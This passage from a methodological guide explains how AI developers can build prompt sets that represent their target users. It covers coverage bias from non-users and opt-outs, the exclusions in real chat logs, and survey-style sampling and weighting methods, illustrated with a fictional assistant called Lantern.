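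*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found little sign that newcomers gradually come to resemble heavy users. If they did, the prompts of today's heavy users could stand in for future usage. The study followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. But individuals barely changed, and most of the shift came from new users who differed from earlier ones. People who became heavy users behaved differently from the start.

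Studies of ChatGPT suggest the opposite. Chatterji and colleagues report that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025, mainly because existing users changed what they asked for. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each person's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart, and found that the share of conversations in which people mainly shared feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. The longer period may explain the difference, or Copilot and ChatGPT users may have different habits. A developer planning a year ahead should allow for both new users and changes in what existing users ask for.

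Over shorter periods this matters less. Williams and colleagues used prompts from GPT-5.2's users to forecast failures in GPT-5.4. They estimate that if everything else in the simulation had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of their worst errors came from other causes, such as tools that behaved differently in the simulation. They suspect that using the most recent conversations would have worked better than drawing on a longer period, as they did. For a model that will be replaced in a few months, recent logs are probably an adequate guide to future requests, at least if the product isn't expanding into new countries.

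### Weighting to users or to everyone

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, argues that a survey of AI users should not be weighted to match the census, as surveys of the public usually are. Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Younger and more educated people are more likely to use them, so weighting the sample to resemble all adults would give extra influence to the kinds of people who mostly don't and, Zou writes, "inject bias rather than remove it". Zou instead multiplied the number of adults in each age and education group by the group's rate of AI use, and weighted the sample to match the result.

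The choice of target population mattered more than any other weighting decision. Weighting to all adults lowered the share of people whose main assistant was ChatGPT from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%. It also reduced the effective sample size from about 1,800 to about 620, because a few respondents from underrepresented groups had to count many times over.

The case for including everyone is that a widely used assistant affects people who have never used it, some of whom will start next year. Ouyang and colleagues counted "the broader population who may be directly or indirectly affected" among InstructGPT's stakeholders. If the developer trains only for present users, the assistant may improve least for people who have so far found no reason to use it.

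A hypothetical town has 500 adults over 60, of whom 100 use an assistant, and 500 younger adults, of whom 400 do. If 30% of the older users and 10% of the younger ones mainly ask about health, then 14% of all users do. If the developer weights the users to match the ages of all the town's adults, the figure becomes 20%.

For the present users, 20% is wrong, as Zou would predict. If the younger non-users resemble the younger users, whether 20% is right for the whole town depends on the 400 older people who don't use the assistant. It is correct if they would ask about health as often as the older users do. If half of them would mainly ask about health, the true figure is 28%, and weighting has closed less than half of the gap between the unweighted figure and the true one. If only 5% of them would, the true figure is 10%, and weighting has moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

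Zou is right about the survey, which asked what AI users do and think now, since a non-user has no main assistant to report. People who want to include everyone can also be right, because a developer choosing training prompts is partly deciding who will find the next model useful. But reweighting existing users to represent everyone is a poor method, since it assumes that non-users want the same things as users of the same age. Checking or replacing that assumption requires information from people who don't use the assistant.

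### What a non-user's request could be

Weighting can't add people who have sent no messages, just as it couldn't add the adults who had no landline. The developer has to define what a non-user's requests are, and can do so in at least three ways.

The requests of someone who has never used an assistant, such as a retired bus driver, could be defined as whatever he would ask if he started. A developer can find out by giving people like him access and recording what they type. This at least produces real prompts, but early requests may not be typical. Hicke and Tomlinson found that habits barely change, which suggests that they are, but OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up. This definition fits a developer whose target is expected future users.

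His requests could also be defined as the ones that would help him most. If he is entitled to a heating allowance he has never heard of, he won't ask about it, however long the developer records him. An advice charity could probably say what people in his position tend to miss. This definition suits a public service, whose job includes reaching people who don't know what to ask for. But it means somebody else decides what he needs, and it may produce prompts that no one ever sends. It would be more realistic to write a vague question he might ask, such as how to cut his gas bill, and reward answers that mention the allowance.

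The third possibility is that he never asks the assistant anything himself, but other people's requests affect him. A neighbour might use it to write a complaint about his dog, or a relative might ask it how to get control of his savings. Designers call such people indirect stakeholders. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether a public-facing AI system makes everyone a stakeholder. If it does, "everyone affected" is too broad a group to sample from, and the developer has to name particular effects, such as complaints, references or medical decisions about someone else.

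Prompts of this kind may already be in the log, under the neighbour's account. The developer can include more of them, but that alone won't protect the bus driver. If the reward r(x, y) measures only how pleased the neighbour is, adding these prompts will train the model to write more damaging complaints. The developer has to account for the driver's interests when choosing the people who judge the answers or setting the rules they follow. No choice of prompts or judges will satisfy everyone because, as Ouyang and colleagues say, a system can't be aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

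### A target statement for a fictional assistant

A prompt set can combine these targets by reserving a share for each. The developer should write down the shares before drawing any prompts, so that nobody can later claim that an unplanned mix was intended.

Lantern is an imaginary free assistant for the public in Kenya, in English and Swahili. Its next version, Lantern 3, will be in service for a year, and its developer expects a quarter of that year's users to be newcomers. The developer wants to serve people equally, so it counts people and not messages. It defines newcomers' requests as what they ask when they start, and it handles harm to third parties in a separate part of the set. Its target statement might read:

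> The prompt set for Lantern 3 contains 20,000 prompts. Of these, 18,000 represent the adults in Kenya who will send Lantern at least one message between March 2027 and February 2028, with each person counting equally. The other 2,000 represent requests for which a bad answer could cause serious harm, however rare they are. Present users supply 13,500 of the 18,000. The team draws one adult account at random for each of these prompts, from the accounts active between September and November 2026 that allow training. It then draws one conversation from each account and one message from that conversation, and keeps everything before the message as the prefix. Newcomers supply the other 4,500. The team recruits 1,500 adults who have never used Lantern but expect to start within a year, and records the first three requests each of them makes. Doctors, lawyers and debt advisers list the types of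 request that belong among the 2,000 prompts about serious harm. At least 500 of these must concern a person other than the sender, such as a tenant, a patient or an elderly relative. People who opt out of training or use Lantern without an account belong to the target population, but the team cannot sample them, so it will publish an estimate of how many there are. Children and business customers are outside the target. The set fails if the most active 5% of eligible accounts supply less than 4.5% or more than 5.5% of the present users' prompts. It also fails if, in the batches that update the model, newcomers supply less than 23% or more than 27% of the prompts that come from present users and newcomers.

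## Finding out who is missing from the logs

Lantern's developer has promised to publish an estimate of how many people in its target population it cannot sample. To make that estimate, its team has to identify where people drop out between the target population and the prompt pool. Some never open a chatbot, or prefer a rival's. Others use Lantern but delete their chats or don't let the developer train on them. Filters then remove some of the remaining chats. For each of these losses, the team has to estimate how many people it excludes and how much their requests differ from those left in the pool.

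### The size of the error

Let U be the share of the target population that is missing from the prompt pool. Take one type of request, such as questions about health. Let C be its share of the requests that covered people make, and M its share of the requests that missing people would make. If each person counts equally, the true share T is

T = (1 − U) × C + U × M

The pool shows only C. The coverage bias is the difference between C and T:

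C − T = C − (1 − U) × C − U × M = U × (C − M)

The bias is the missing share of people multiplied by the difference between covered and missing people's needs. Suppose 51% of adults are missing, and a type of request makes up 10% of users' needs and 20% of non-users'. The bias is 0.51 × (10 − 20), or −5.1 percentage points. The true share is 15.1%, so a set of 10,000 prompts should contain 1,510 of this type, but one drawn from the logs will have about 1,000. A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias, because the formula doesn't include sample size.

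The bias is zero if nobody is missing, or if the missing people want the same things as everyone else. A log that leaves out half the population can therefore give an accurate estimate of how often people want help with recipes but a badly wrong one for debt.

The developer can get C from the log and estimate U roughly from surveys, but usually nobody knows M. If the developer knows nothing about M, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the true share in the example could be anything from 4.9% to 55.9%. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about people whose requests the developer has never seen.

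### Adults who never use a chatbot

In the United States, the largest group missing from the logs is people who never use chatbots, and so have no chats for privacy settings to exclude. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026, which found that 51% never use one. That share rises from 34% of adults under 30 to 77% of those aged 65 and over. It is about half among White, Black and Hispanic adults, and 29% among English-speaking Asian adults.

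Whether these people count as missing depends on the target. Lantern's target includes only people who will use it within the year, and few of Pew's non-users expect to start using chatbots that soon. Five percent thought they were very or extremely likely to start and 16% somewhat likely, while 67% thought it unlikely. If everyone who thought it at least somewhat likely did start, they would add about 11 percentage points to the 49% of adults who already use chatbots. A developer that aims to represent all adults is missing many more people, because its target includes every non-user.

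Gottfried and colleagues also asked non-users about five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

Weighting by age, education and so on assumes that users and non-users who share those characteristics want to ask the same things. If they do, statisticians call the non-users' requests "missing at random". If people are absent for reasons connected to the requests themselves, the requests are "missing not at random".

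Pew's results suggest that many people are missing from the logs for reasons connected to what they would ask or how they would ask it. People who worry about privacy have the most reason to stay away when their questions concern a diagnosis or their immigration status, and people who doubt a chatbot's accuracy have the most reason to avoid it when a mistake would have serious consequences. People who don't know how to use a chatbot would probably write differently from those who do, perhaps leaving out the facts that matter, so the logs lack their way of asking as well as their subjects.

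This is an inference, since the survey covered people's reasons and not what they would ask. Lack of interest, the most common reason, is especially hard to interpret because it could mean that someone has few questions or that nobody has shown them a suitable use.

### Why other surveys find more users

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 American adults that Elon University ran in May 2026, in which 65% had used a large language model in the past week. In Pew's survey, only 49% ever use a chatbot, even though that is a looser test. Growth in use over the three months between the surveys probably explains only a little of the difference.

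The two surveys have similar figures for ChatGPT (43% in Elon's and 44% in Pew's) but different ones for Google's Gemini (38% and 24%). Some of Elon's respondents may have counted reading the AI-written summaries above Google's search results as using Gemini, whereas Pew asked about "AI chatbots". According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 60% of adults read summaries of this kind. Neither team tested this explanation.

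The US Census Bureau's figure is also higher than Pew's. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) puts it at 57% in June 2025, but the question was whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, so the figure can include people who hadn't used it themselves. The data are more useful for comparing groups. Household use was 40% at incomes under $25,000 and 77% at $150,000 or more, and it was 30% among people who hadn't finished high school and 75% among those with a bachelor's degree.

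If a broader definition of use lowers the share of adults who are non-users from 51% to 35%, the bias in the earlier example falls from 5.1 points to 3.5. But the broader definition doesn't add anyone to the log, because someone who only reads an AI summary above her search results has sent no message to an assistant. An audit should count someone as a user only if they have written to the developer's own product.

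### Users of other assistants

By that standard, every developer is missing more people than the industry as a whole. In Pew's survey, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 6% Claude, while 51% used no chatbot. Besides that 51%, OpenAI is missing the about 5% who use only other chatbots, and Anthropic is missing the about 43% who use chatbots but not Claude.

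People also use different assistants for different things. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in an earlier study of Claude. They attribute the gap partly to the two assistants having different users. The Claude study was also limited to conversations that might involve an occupational task, which would raise its figure. Rainie and Anderson found that 41% of adults use two or more chatbots. If a woman uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for recipes, each company has an incomplete record of what she wants, even though she appears in both logs.

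The same thing can happen between one company's products. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents, which write and run code on their own. Programming requests would then fall in the chat log while rising elsewhere. OpenAI warns that, for this reason, its public usage data probably underrepresent business and technical requests.

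AI companies occasionally obtain chats from a rival's assistant. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people can import their chats from other assistants, and Google may train on them. This adds missing requests only from people who switched to Gemini or tried it, and the imported chats contain another company's answers.

### Refusing training use

People who use the right product can still keep their chats out of training, and how easily they can do so depends on the company. OpenAI trains on chats unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic told existing users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that to keep using Claude after October 8, 2025, they would have to choose whether to allow training. Google links training to a setting called Keep Activity, which also controls whether chats appear in the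 user's history. Google says that in November 2024 an earlier version of this setting was on by default for adults and off for under-18s. Microsoft describes the rules for the version of Copilot that it replaced in August 2026.

| Developer | Chats in personal accounts | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Trains on it only if the organisation opts in |
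| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user allows it | Applies separate commercial terms |
| Google | Trains on them while Keep Activity is on | May apply different terms to work and school accounts |
| Microsoft (older Copilot app) | Trained on them unless the user opted out | Did not train on work accounts |

None of these policies gives the number of people who refuse. That number alone would not reveal the bias, because the default affects which people refuse as well as how many. Suppose 14% of all users' requests concern serious personal trouble. If training is on by default, perhaps only 10% of users find the setting and turn it off, but 32% of their requests are about such trouble. The share in the remaining pool is then 12%, two points too low. If the company makes everyone choose, half might refuse, including many who have little to hide. If the share is 15% among those who refuse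 and 13% among the rest, the pool is only one point too low, even though five times as many people are missing from it.

OpenAI excludes business data by default and invites API customers to share it to help guide future training, so the pool contains data only from organisations that volunteered. A hospital or law firm is probably less likely to volunteer than a games company.

People can also withhold single conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude temporary or "incognito" chats from general training. A user might leave training on for years and open a temporary chat only to ask about a sexually transmitted infection. An audit that counts accounts would record her as covered, although the log lacks her most sensitive request. Deleting a conversation has a similar effect at Anthropic, which doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. The bias formula still works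 if U is the missing share of requests instead of people. A developer could estimate that share by counting temporary chats without reading them, if its privacy terms allow it.

Feedback buttons can bring in chats from people who have opted out of training. If a Gemini user has turned Keep Activity off but sends feedback, Google may use that feedback and up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats to improve its models. Anthropic's thumbs buttons have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse. People who opt out may therefore appear in the data mainly through conversations they liked or disliked enough to rate, or that were flagged for safety review.

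### OpenAI's documented exclusions

The most complete public list of exclusions comes from OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues started with conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, then removed several kinds of traffic. The right-hand column below is an inference, since the researchers didn't measure the effect of each exclusion.

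| Excluded from the study | Requests probably lost |
|---|---|
| Users who don't allow training use | Those of people who worry about privacy |
| Temporary Chats | Sensitive questions that people ask once |
| Enterprise accounts | Work on confidential documents |
| API traffic | Messages to other companies' apps, such as a charity's advice tool |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Long programming tasks |
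| Conversations with attached files | Forms, letters and test results that people want explained |
| OpenAI employees | Staff trying out their own product |

Leaving out employees probably makes the sample more representative, since they aren't typical of the public. The other exclusions could all cause coverage error if the target is everyone who uses OpenAI's models. The study also left out conversations with faster models, covering only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are "most representative of this filtered slice".

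These exclusions applied to a test, and OpenAI may use different rules to select its training data. The study left out attachments because of a technical limitation, while OpenAI says it may use images and files to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. A developer should therefore audit each dataset separately. Excluding attachments would also affect some countries more than others. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, finding or analysing images and other media accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, though only some of those messages include a file.

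Other rules exclude whole countries. Microsoft did not train the older Copilot on users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. The company argues that diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages, so by its own reasoning the exclusion disadvantaged speakers of Vietnamese or Hausa. Microsoft also left out anyone who was under 18 or hadn't signed in. Excluding children causes no coverage error for Lantern, whose target is adults, but it would cause a serious one in a prompt set for a homework tutor.

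Privacy and safety filters act on whatever remains. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes tools that "filter or obfuscate" sensitive data. A request like the tenant's letter stays in the pool if the tool only obscures the address, but not if it discards the whole message. A safety filter that removes violent content may also remove ordinary requests, such as a woman's question about how to record her partner's threats. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded banned accounts, which presumably removed some people whom OpenAI had banned by mistake.

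The loss from filtering is the easiest to measure, because the developer has the chats that the filter removes as well as those it keeps. It can classify a sample of the permitted chats by type of request, run the filter, and compare each type's share before and after. To measure any other loss, it has to find out about requests that it doesn't have or isn't allowed to use.

Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat. Lantern's team has to choose the accounts before it removes this link, because it could not draw one prompt per person afterward.

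### Early adopters in old logs

An old log can also misrepresent today's users. Chatterji and colleagues used first names to estimate the balance of men and women on ChatGPT. Among users whose names they could classify, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first few months after the November 2022 launch to 48% by June 2025.

This change also affects what people ask for. People with typically feminine names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while those with typically masculine names more often wanted technical help, information or media. A log from early 2023 therefore probably contains a larger share of technical questions than today's users ask, even if the developer sampled perfectly.

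Usage is still uneven by age. Among adults who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent 46% of the messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share, although older users were gaining. In France and Czechia, the share from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in the year to mid-2026. Only about 23% of messages from users under 26 were related to work. That share generally rose with age but dropped to 16% among those 66 and over. A developer who treats everyone over 50 as a single stratum would miss this drop.

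Old chats can misrepresent even the people who wrote them, because people change how they use ChatGPT. Existing users account for most of its shift away from work. In the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

How much of this history ends up in a prompt set depends on how the developer combines the months. Chatterji and colleagues' message counts are enough to work out the effect for June 2024 and June 2025:

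| Source of the prompts | Share unrelated to work |
|---|---|
| June 2024 only | 53% |
| Equal numbers from both months | 63% |
| Both months, in proportion to traffic | 70% |
| June 2025 only | 73% |

Traffic grew almost sixfold between the two months, so a random sample of all messages comes mostly from the later one. Early adopters are more overrepresented when a developer samples equally from each month, or keeps using an old prompt set because it has already paid people to judge the answers. Sampling by message also favours early adopters in recent logs, because people who signed up earlier still send more messages per person.

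Some old prompts stay in use for years. WildChat, which supplied 14% of Olmo 3's example conversations, dates from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts made from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT logs. Age may not explain the whole gap, because WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's in other ways. How long a company can reuse a chat also depends on its storage rules. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but Anthropic can keep a chat for five years if the user allows training, so something a Claude user typed in late 2025 could still help train a model in 2030.

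### Countries and languages

ChatGPT's users have spread geographically as well. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. In the first quarter of 2026, Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd in OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person, and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the second quarter. An auditor can't work out U from these rankings, because a country can rise nine places while most of its adults still don't use ChatGPT.

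The early male majority also persists in some countries. OpenAI finds that people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide, but that masculine names are most dominant in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. A developer that checked only the global balance would conclude that women were well represented, but could still have very few prompts from women in Mali.

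The people missing from each country's log may also want different things. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied a large set of anonymised conversations with a free chatbot. Schoolwork and learning were the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones. In richer countries they were less common and leisure use was more common. A prompt set drawn mostly from rich countries will therefore probably have too few questions from students. But the study covers early adopters, who in poor countries may be unusually likely to be students, so the share of students could fall as more people start using chatbots.

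Daepp and Slaughter also found too much English in places where the models of the time handled the main local languages badly. A Swahili speaker may write to an assistant in English because the assistant's Swahili is poor. Her messages are then logged as English, so the log understates the demand for Swahili. Others stop using the assistant altogether, which is part of the feedback loop between a model and its logs. Lantern's team should therefore ask people which language they would prefer instead of relying on the language they typed.

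Published language figures can leave out the smallest groups. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT users since July 2023, but OpenAI compared only languages with at least a million active users. Logs that include a language may still miss many of the people who speak it. OpenAI does not operate in Iran or China, so its Persian and Chinese prompts come largely from people who live elsewhere. Someone in Toronto who asks in Persian about renting a flat needs different advice from someone in Tehran.

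### A worked audit

When several groups are missing for different reasons, the bias is the sum of their separate contributions:

C − T = Σ_k U_k × (C − M_k)

U_k is the share of the target population that drops out at step k, and M_k is the share of that group's requests that are of the type in question. Each person should count only once, at the first step where they drop out, or the audit will overestimate the loss.

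Suppose that Lantern's prompt pool covers 475 of every 1,000 people in its target population, and that 8% of their requests are about health. The team's estimates for the other 525 might look like this:

| Reason for being missing | People per 1,000 | Requests about health | Contribution to bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't started using Lantern | 250 | 12% | −1.00 |
| Uses it without an account | 100 | 10% | −0.20 |
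| Refuses training use | 130 | 14% | −0.78 |
| Uses only temporary chats, or deletes everything | 20 | 20% | −0.24 |
| Loses every chat to a filter | 25 | 30% | −0.55 |

The contributions add up to −2.77 points, so the true share of health requests is about 10.8%. The team can measure the filters' effect directly and learn about newcomers from the 1,500 it plans to recruit. For the other three groups, it would have to survey people about what they use Lantern for, and those who refuse to let their data be used for training may well refuse the survey too. It should therefore publish a range for these groups. If 25% of the requests from people who refuse training use were about health, instead of 14%, their contribution would be −2.21 points and the total −4.20.

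A smaller missing group can be more urgent than a larger one. The filters remove a quarter as many people as the lack of an account, but they cause almost three times as much bias. The loss from filters is also the only one in the table that the team can reduce without having to persuade anyone. For example, the team could replace names and addresses with placeholders instead of discarding the whole chat.

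## Drawing and weighting the sample

Even after a developer has recovered as many chats as it can, the pool will contain too many requests from some people and too few from others. The developer can correct this while drawing the prompts, which is usually better, or afterwards by weighting them.

Suppose an American developer wants 10,000 prompts that represent all adults, and its users have the same age profile as the chatbot users in the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues. That survey found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. People aged 65 and over make up 24% of adults, based on counts in the US Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). Those aged 18 to 29 make up 19.8%, according to Langer Research's benchmarks for an April 2025 poll. The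 shares for the two middle groups are estimates because the Census Bureau's age bands don't match Pew's.

Each group's share of users follows from its share of adults and its rate of use. The last two columns are invented.

| Age | Share of adults | Share of users | Share of messages | Requests about health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 27% | 50% | 5% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 42% | 35% | 8% |
| 50–64 | 23% | 20% | 13% | 12% |
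| 65 and over | 24% | 11% | 2% | 20% |

If non-users asked the same things as users their age, 11.2% of adults' requests would be about health. The share of health prompts in a good prompt set should be close to that.

### Random, stratified and clustered draws

In a simple random sample, every prompt in the pool has the same inclusion probability, π = n/N, where n is the size of the sample and N the size of the pool. If the developer draws 10,000 messages this way, about 5,000 will come from adults under 30 and 200 from people aged 65 and over. About 7.3% will be about health. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's figure and the pool's, is

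SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

where p is the share of prompts about health. Here it is 0.26 percentage points. The sample describes the pool very precisely, but its figure is almost four points too low for adults as a whole.

In a stratified sample, the developer draws separately from each stratum h, taking n_h of its N_h prompts, so the inclusion probability is n_h/N_h. It can take 2,000 prompts from the youngest group, 3,300 and 2,300 from the next two, and 2,400 from the oldest. The set then matches the adult population without any weights, and the health share comes out at about 11.2%. If P_h is the stratum's share of adults and p_h its share of health requests, then

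SE² = Σ_h P_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

which gives a standard error of 0.31 points. The oldest group sends only 2% of messages, but a pool of a million messages still has 20,000 of theirs to choose from. A developer with a large log and known ages therefore has little reason to weight by age.

A developer can stratify by language or type of request as well as by demographic group. It can also sample more from a stratum than its share, as it might for requests where a bad answer could do serious harm. Pollsters do this when they want to study a small group. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, explain that Pew selected every non-Hispanic Asian member of its survey panel for its February survey, then weighted their answers down to the group's true share of the population.

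In a clustered sample, the developer first draws people and then takes several prompts from each. Pollsters who interview face to face often choose a few neighbourhoods and visit many homes in each, which saves travel. The cost is that members of a cluster resemble one another. If each cluster supplies m prompts and the correlation between prompts from the same cluster is ρ_c, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

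design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ_c

Suppose the 2,400 prompts from older people come from 120 people with 20 prompts each, and the correlation between prompts from the same person is 0.2. The design effect is 4.8, so the prompts provide about as much information as 500 prompts from different people. If they come from 600 people with four prompts each, they provide about as much as 1,500.

Sampling messages involves no travel costs, so a developer rarely needs to cluster the sample on purpose. But a random sample of messages can be clustered by accident, because heavy users contribute many messages each. Stratifying by age doesn't prevent this, so the developer should check how many different people wrote the prompts in each stratum.

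### Weights from inclusion probabilities

When a developer has drawn prompts with unequal probabilities, it can use those probabilities to work out what the whole pool looks like. The standard method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which statisticians have used since the 1950s:

estimated total = Σ_i y_i/π_i

The sum runs over the prompts in the sample. For a count of health requests, y_i is 1 if prompt i is about health and 0 if it isn't. A prompt with inclusion probability π_i enters the sample in a fraction π_i of draws and contributes y_i/π_i each time, so its average contribution over all draws is y_i. The estimate is right on average as long as every prompt had some chance of selection.

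To estimate a share instead of a total, the developer uses the same weights as in the tram poll, w_i = 1/π_i, and divides by their sum. Zou used this form, called the Hájek estimator, for the survey of AI users:

estimated share = Σ_i w_i y_i / Σ_i w_i

The same weights can be used in training. Replacing y_i with the reward for the model's answer to prompt i gives a weighted version of the objective J.

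If the draw has several stages, the developer multiplies their probabilities to get each message's chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *2025 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2025) describes a weight that accounts for the chance of selecting an address and for the number of adults living there, since someone who lives with two other adults is less likely to be the one who answers. For prompts, the stages might be account, conversation and message. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 of a million accounts, then one conversation from each account and one message from that conversation. If a user has four conversations of ten messages each, each of her messages has a 0.01 × 1/4 × 1/10, or 0.00025, chance of selection, so its weight is 1/0.00025, or 4,000. If a user has sent only one message, that message has a weight of 100.

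With these weights, the sample represents messages, and the first user counts 40 times as much as the second. If a developer drew one prompt per account to count people equally, applying these weights would defeat that purpose. The developer should use only the probability of drawing each account, which is 0.01 for everyone, so every prompt gets the same weight.

### Post-stratification

The developer knows the probabilities for its own draw, but not for the earlier steps that decided what was in the pool. Nobody assigned a retired teacher a 23% chance of using a chatbot. The developer can only compare its sample with outside figures and adjust for the difference, which statisticians call post-stratification:

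w_g = P_g/s_g

P_g is the group's share of the target population, and s_g is its share of the sample. Weighting is most useful when redrawing the sample isn't practical, for example because the developer has already paid people to judge answers to the existing prompts.

The effective sample size measures how much precision the unequal weights cost:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i² = n/(1 + CV²)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. The table shows the results of these formulas for two samples of 10,000 prompts. One sample has a single prompt from each of 10,000 random users, and the other is made up of random messages.

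| | One prompt per user | Random messages |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 18–29 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Weight, 30–49 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Weight, 50–64 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| Weight, 65 and over | 2.18 | 12.00 |
| Effective sample size | 8,360 | 2,720 |

After weighting, both samples give the right figure of 11.2% for health. But in the second, 200 prompts from older people carry 24% of the total weight, and each counts as much as 30 prompts from the youngest group. The standard error is 0.73 points, more than twice that of the stratified draw, which also used 10,000 prompts. It would be higher if the 200 prompts came from only 40 or 50 people. In a long training run, the weights might also lose their effect.

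A group with no prompts in the sample can't have a weight, since s_g is zero. Such gaps soon appear when a developer combines several characteristics. Four age groups, four levels of education, four regions and two languages make 128 cells, 32 of them for people aged 65 and over. Two hundred prompts spread across those 32 cells would average about six per cell, and some cells would probably be empty. Developers usually merge cells to fix this, which assumes that the merged groups ask for the same things. If the developer merges the two oldest groups in the message sample, the health estimate falls to 9.8%, because most of the merged group's prompts come from people aged 50 to 64.

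The weights also don't correct for differences between older users and older non-users, as in the example of the town. If 30% of the older non-users' requests would be about health, the true share for all adults is about 13%, but the weighted sample would still give 11.2%, with the same standard error.

### Raking and trimming

A developer may know how many adults are over 50 and how many have a degree, but not how many are both. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, needs only the separate totals. It adjusts the weights to match the first characteristic, then the second, and repeats until both match:

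new weight = old weight × (target share of the group / its current weighted share)

Suppose 47% of adults are 50 or over and 35% have a degree. The developer has 10,000 prompts, half of them from people with degrees.

| Group | Prompts | After matching age | After matching education | After matching age again | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, no degree | 3,500 | 2,688 | 3,521 | 3,498 | 1.00 |
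| Under 50, degree | 3,400 | 2,612 | 1,815 | 1,802 | 0.53 |
| 50 and over, no degree | 1,500 | 2,274 | 2,979 | 3,002 | 2.00 |
| 50 and over, degree | 1,600 | 2,426 | 1,685 | 1,698 | 1.06 |

Matching education slightly disturbs the age totals, so the developer must match age again, but after three steps both are correct to within one prompt in 10,000. Raking doesn't guarantee that each combination of age and education is weighted correctly. If the true number of older people without degrees is higher than the two totals and the sample's pattern imply, their weight will be too low.

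Weighting by more characteristics also reduces precision. When Zou weighted by industry as well as age and education, the effective sample size fell from about 1,800 to about 1,320, while the main estimates moved by only 0.7 points on average. Industry was still useful for comparing workers in different sectors. For a prompt set, a characteristic is worth including if it affects both who is in the pool and what people ask for.

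Trimming limits the damage from extreme weights. The developer replaces each weight above a cap c with the cap itself:

trimmed weight = min(w_i, c)

Ipsos (2026) describes raking the weights, trimming outliers where necessary, and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to the sample size. Gottfried and colleagues trimmed Pew's weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which also raised the smallest weights.

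Trimming makes an estimate more precise but can bias it. If the developer caps the weights in the message sample at 5, the effective sample size rises from 2,720 to about 5,700 and the standard error falls from 0.73 to 0.45 points. But people aged 65 and over then have only 12% of the total weight, and the health estimate drops to 9.8%. That is a bias of 1.4 points, which far outweighs the gain in precision. Pew's rule would not have changed these weights, because 2% of the prompts have them and the 99th percentile is therefore 12. Trimming works best when only a few unusual cases have large weights. If a whole group has a large weight, the developer needs more prompts from that group.

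### When the log has no ages

For all these methods, the developer needs to know which group each prompt belongs to, and a log may contain little more than an account number and text. Some developers ask for age, but few have any reason to ask about education or religion. A developer could try to infer these characteristics, as OpenAI's economists did when they estimated gender from first names. But gender is hard to infer from names that both sexes use or that are rare in the reference lists, and names are a poor guide to education. Text contains more clues, but people also write on behalf of others, as when a daughter asks about her father's pension.

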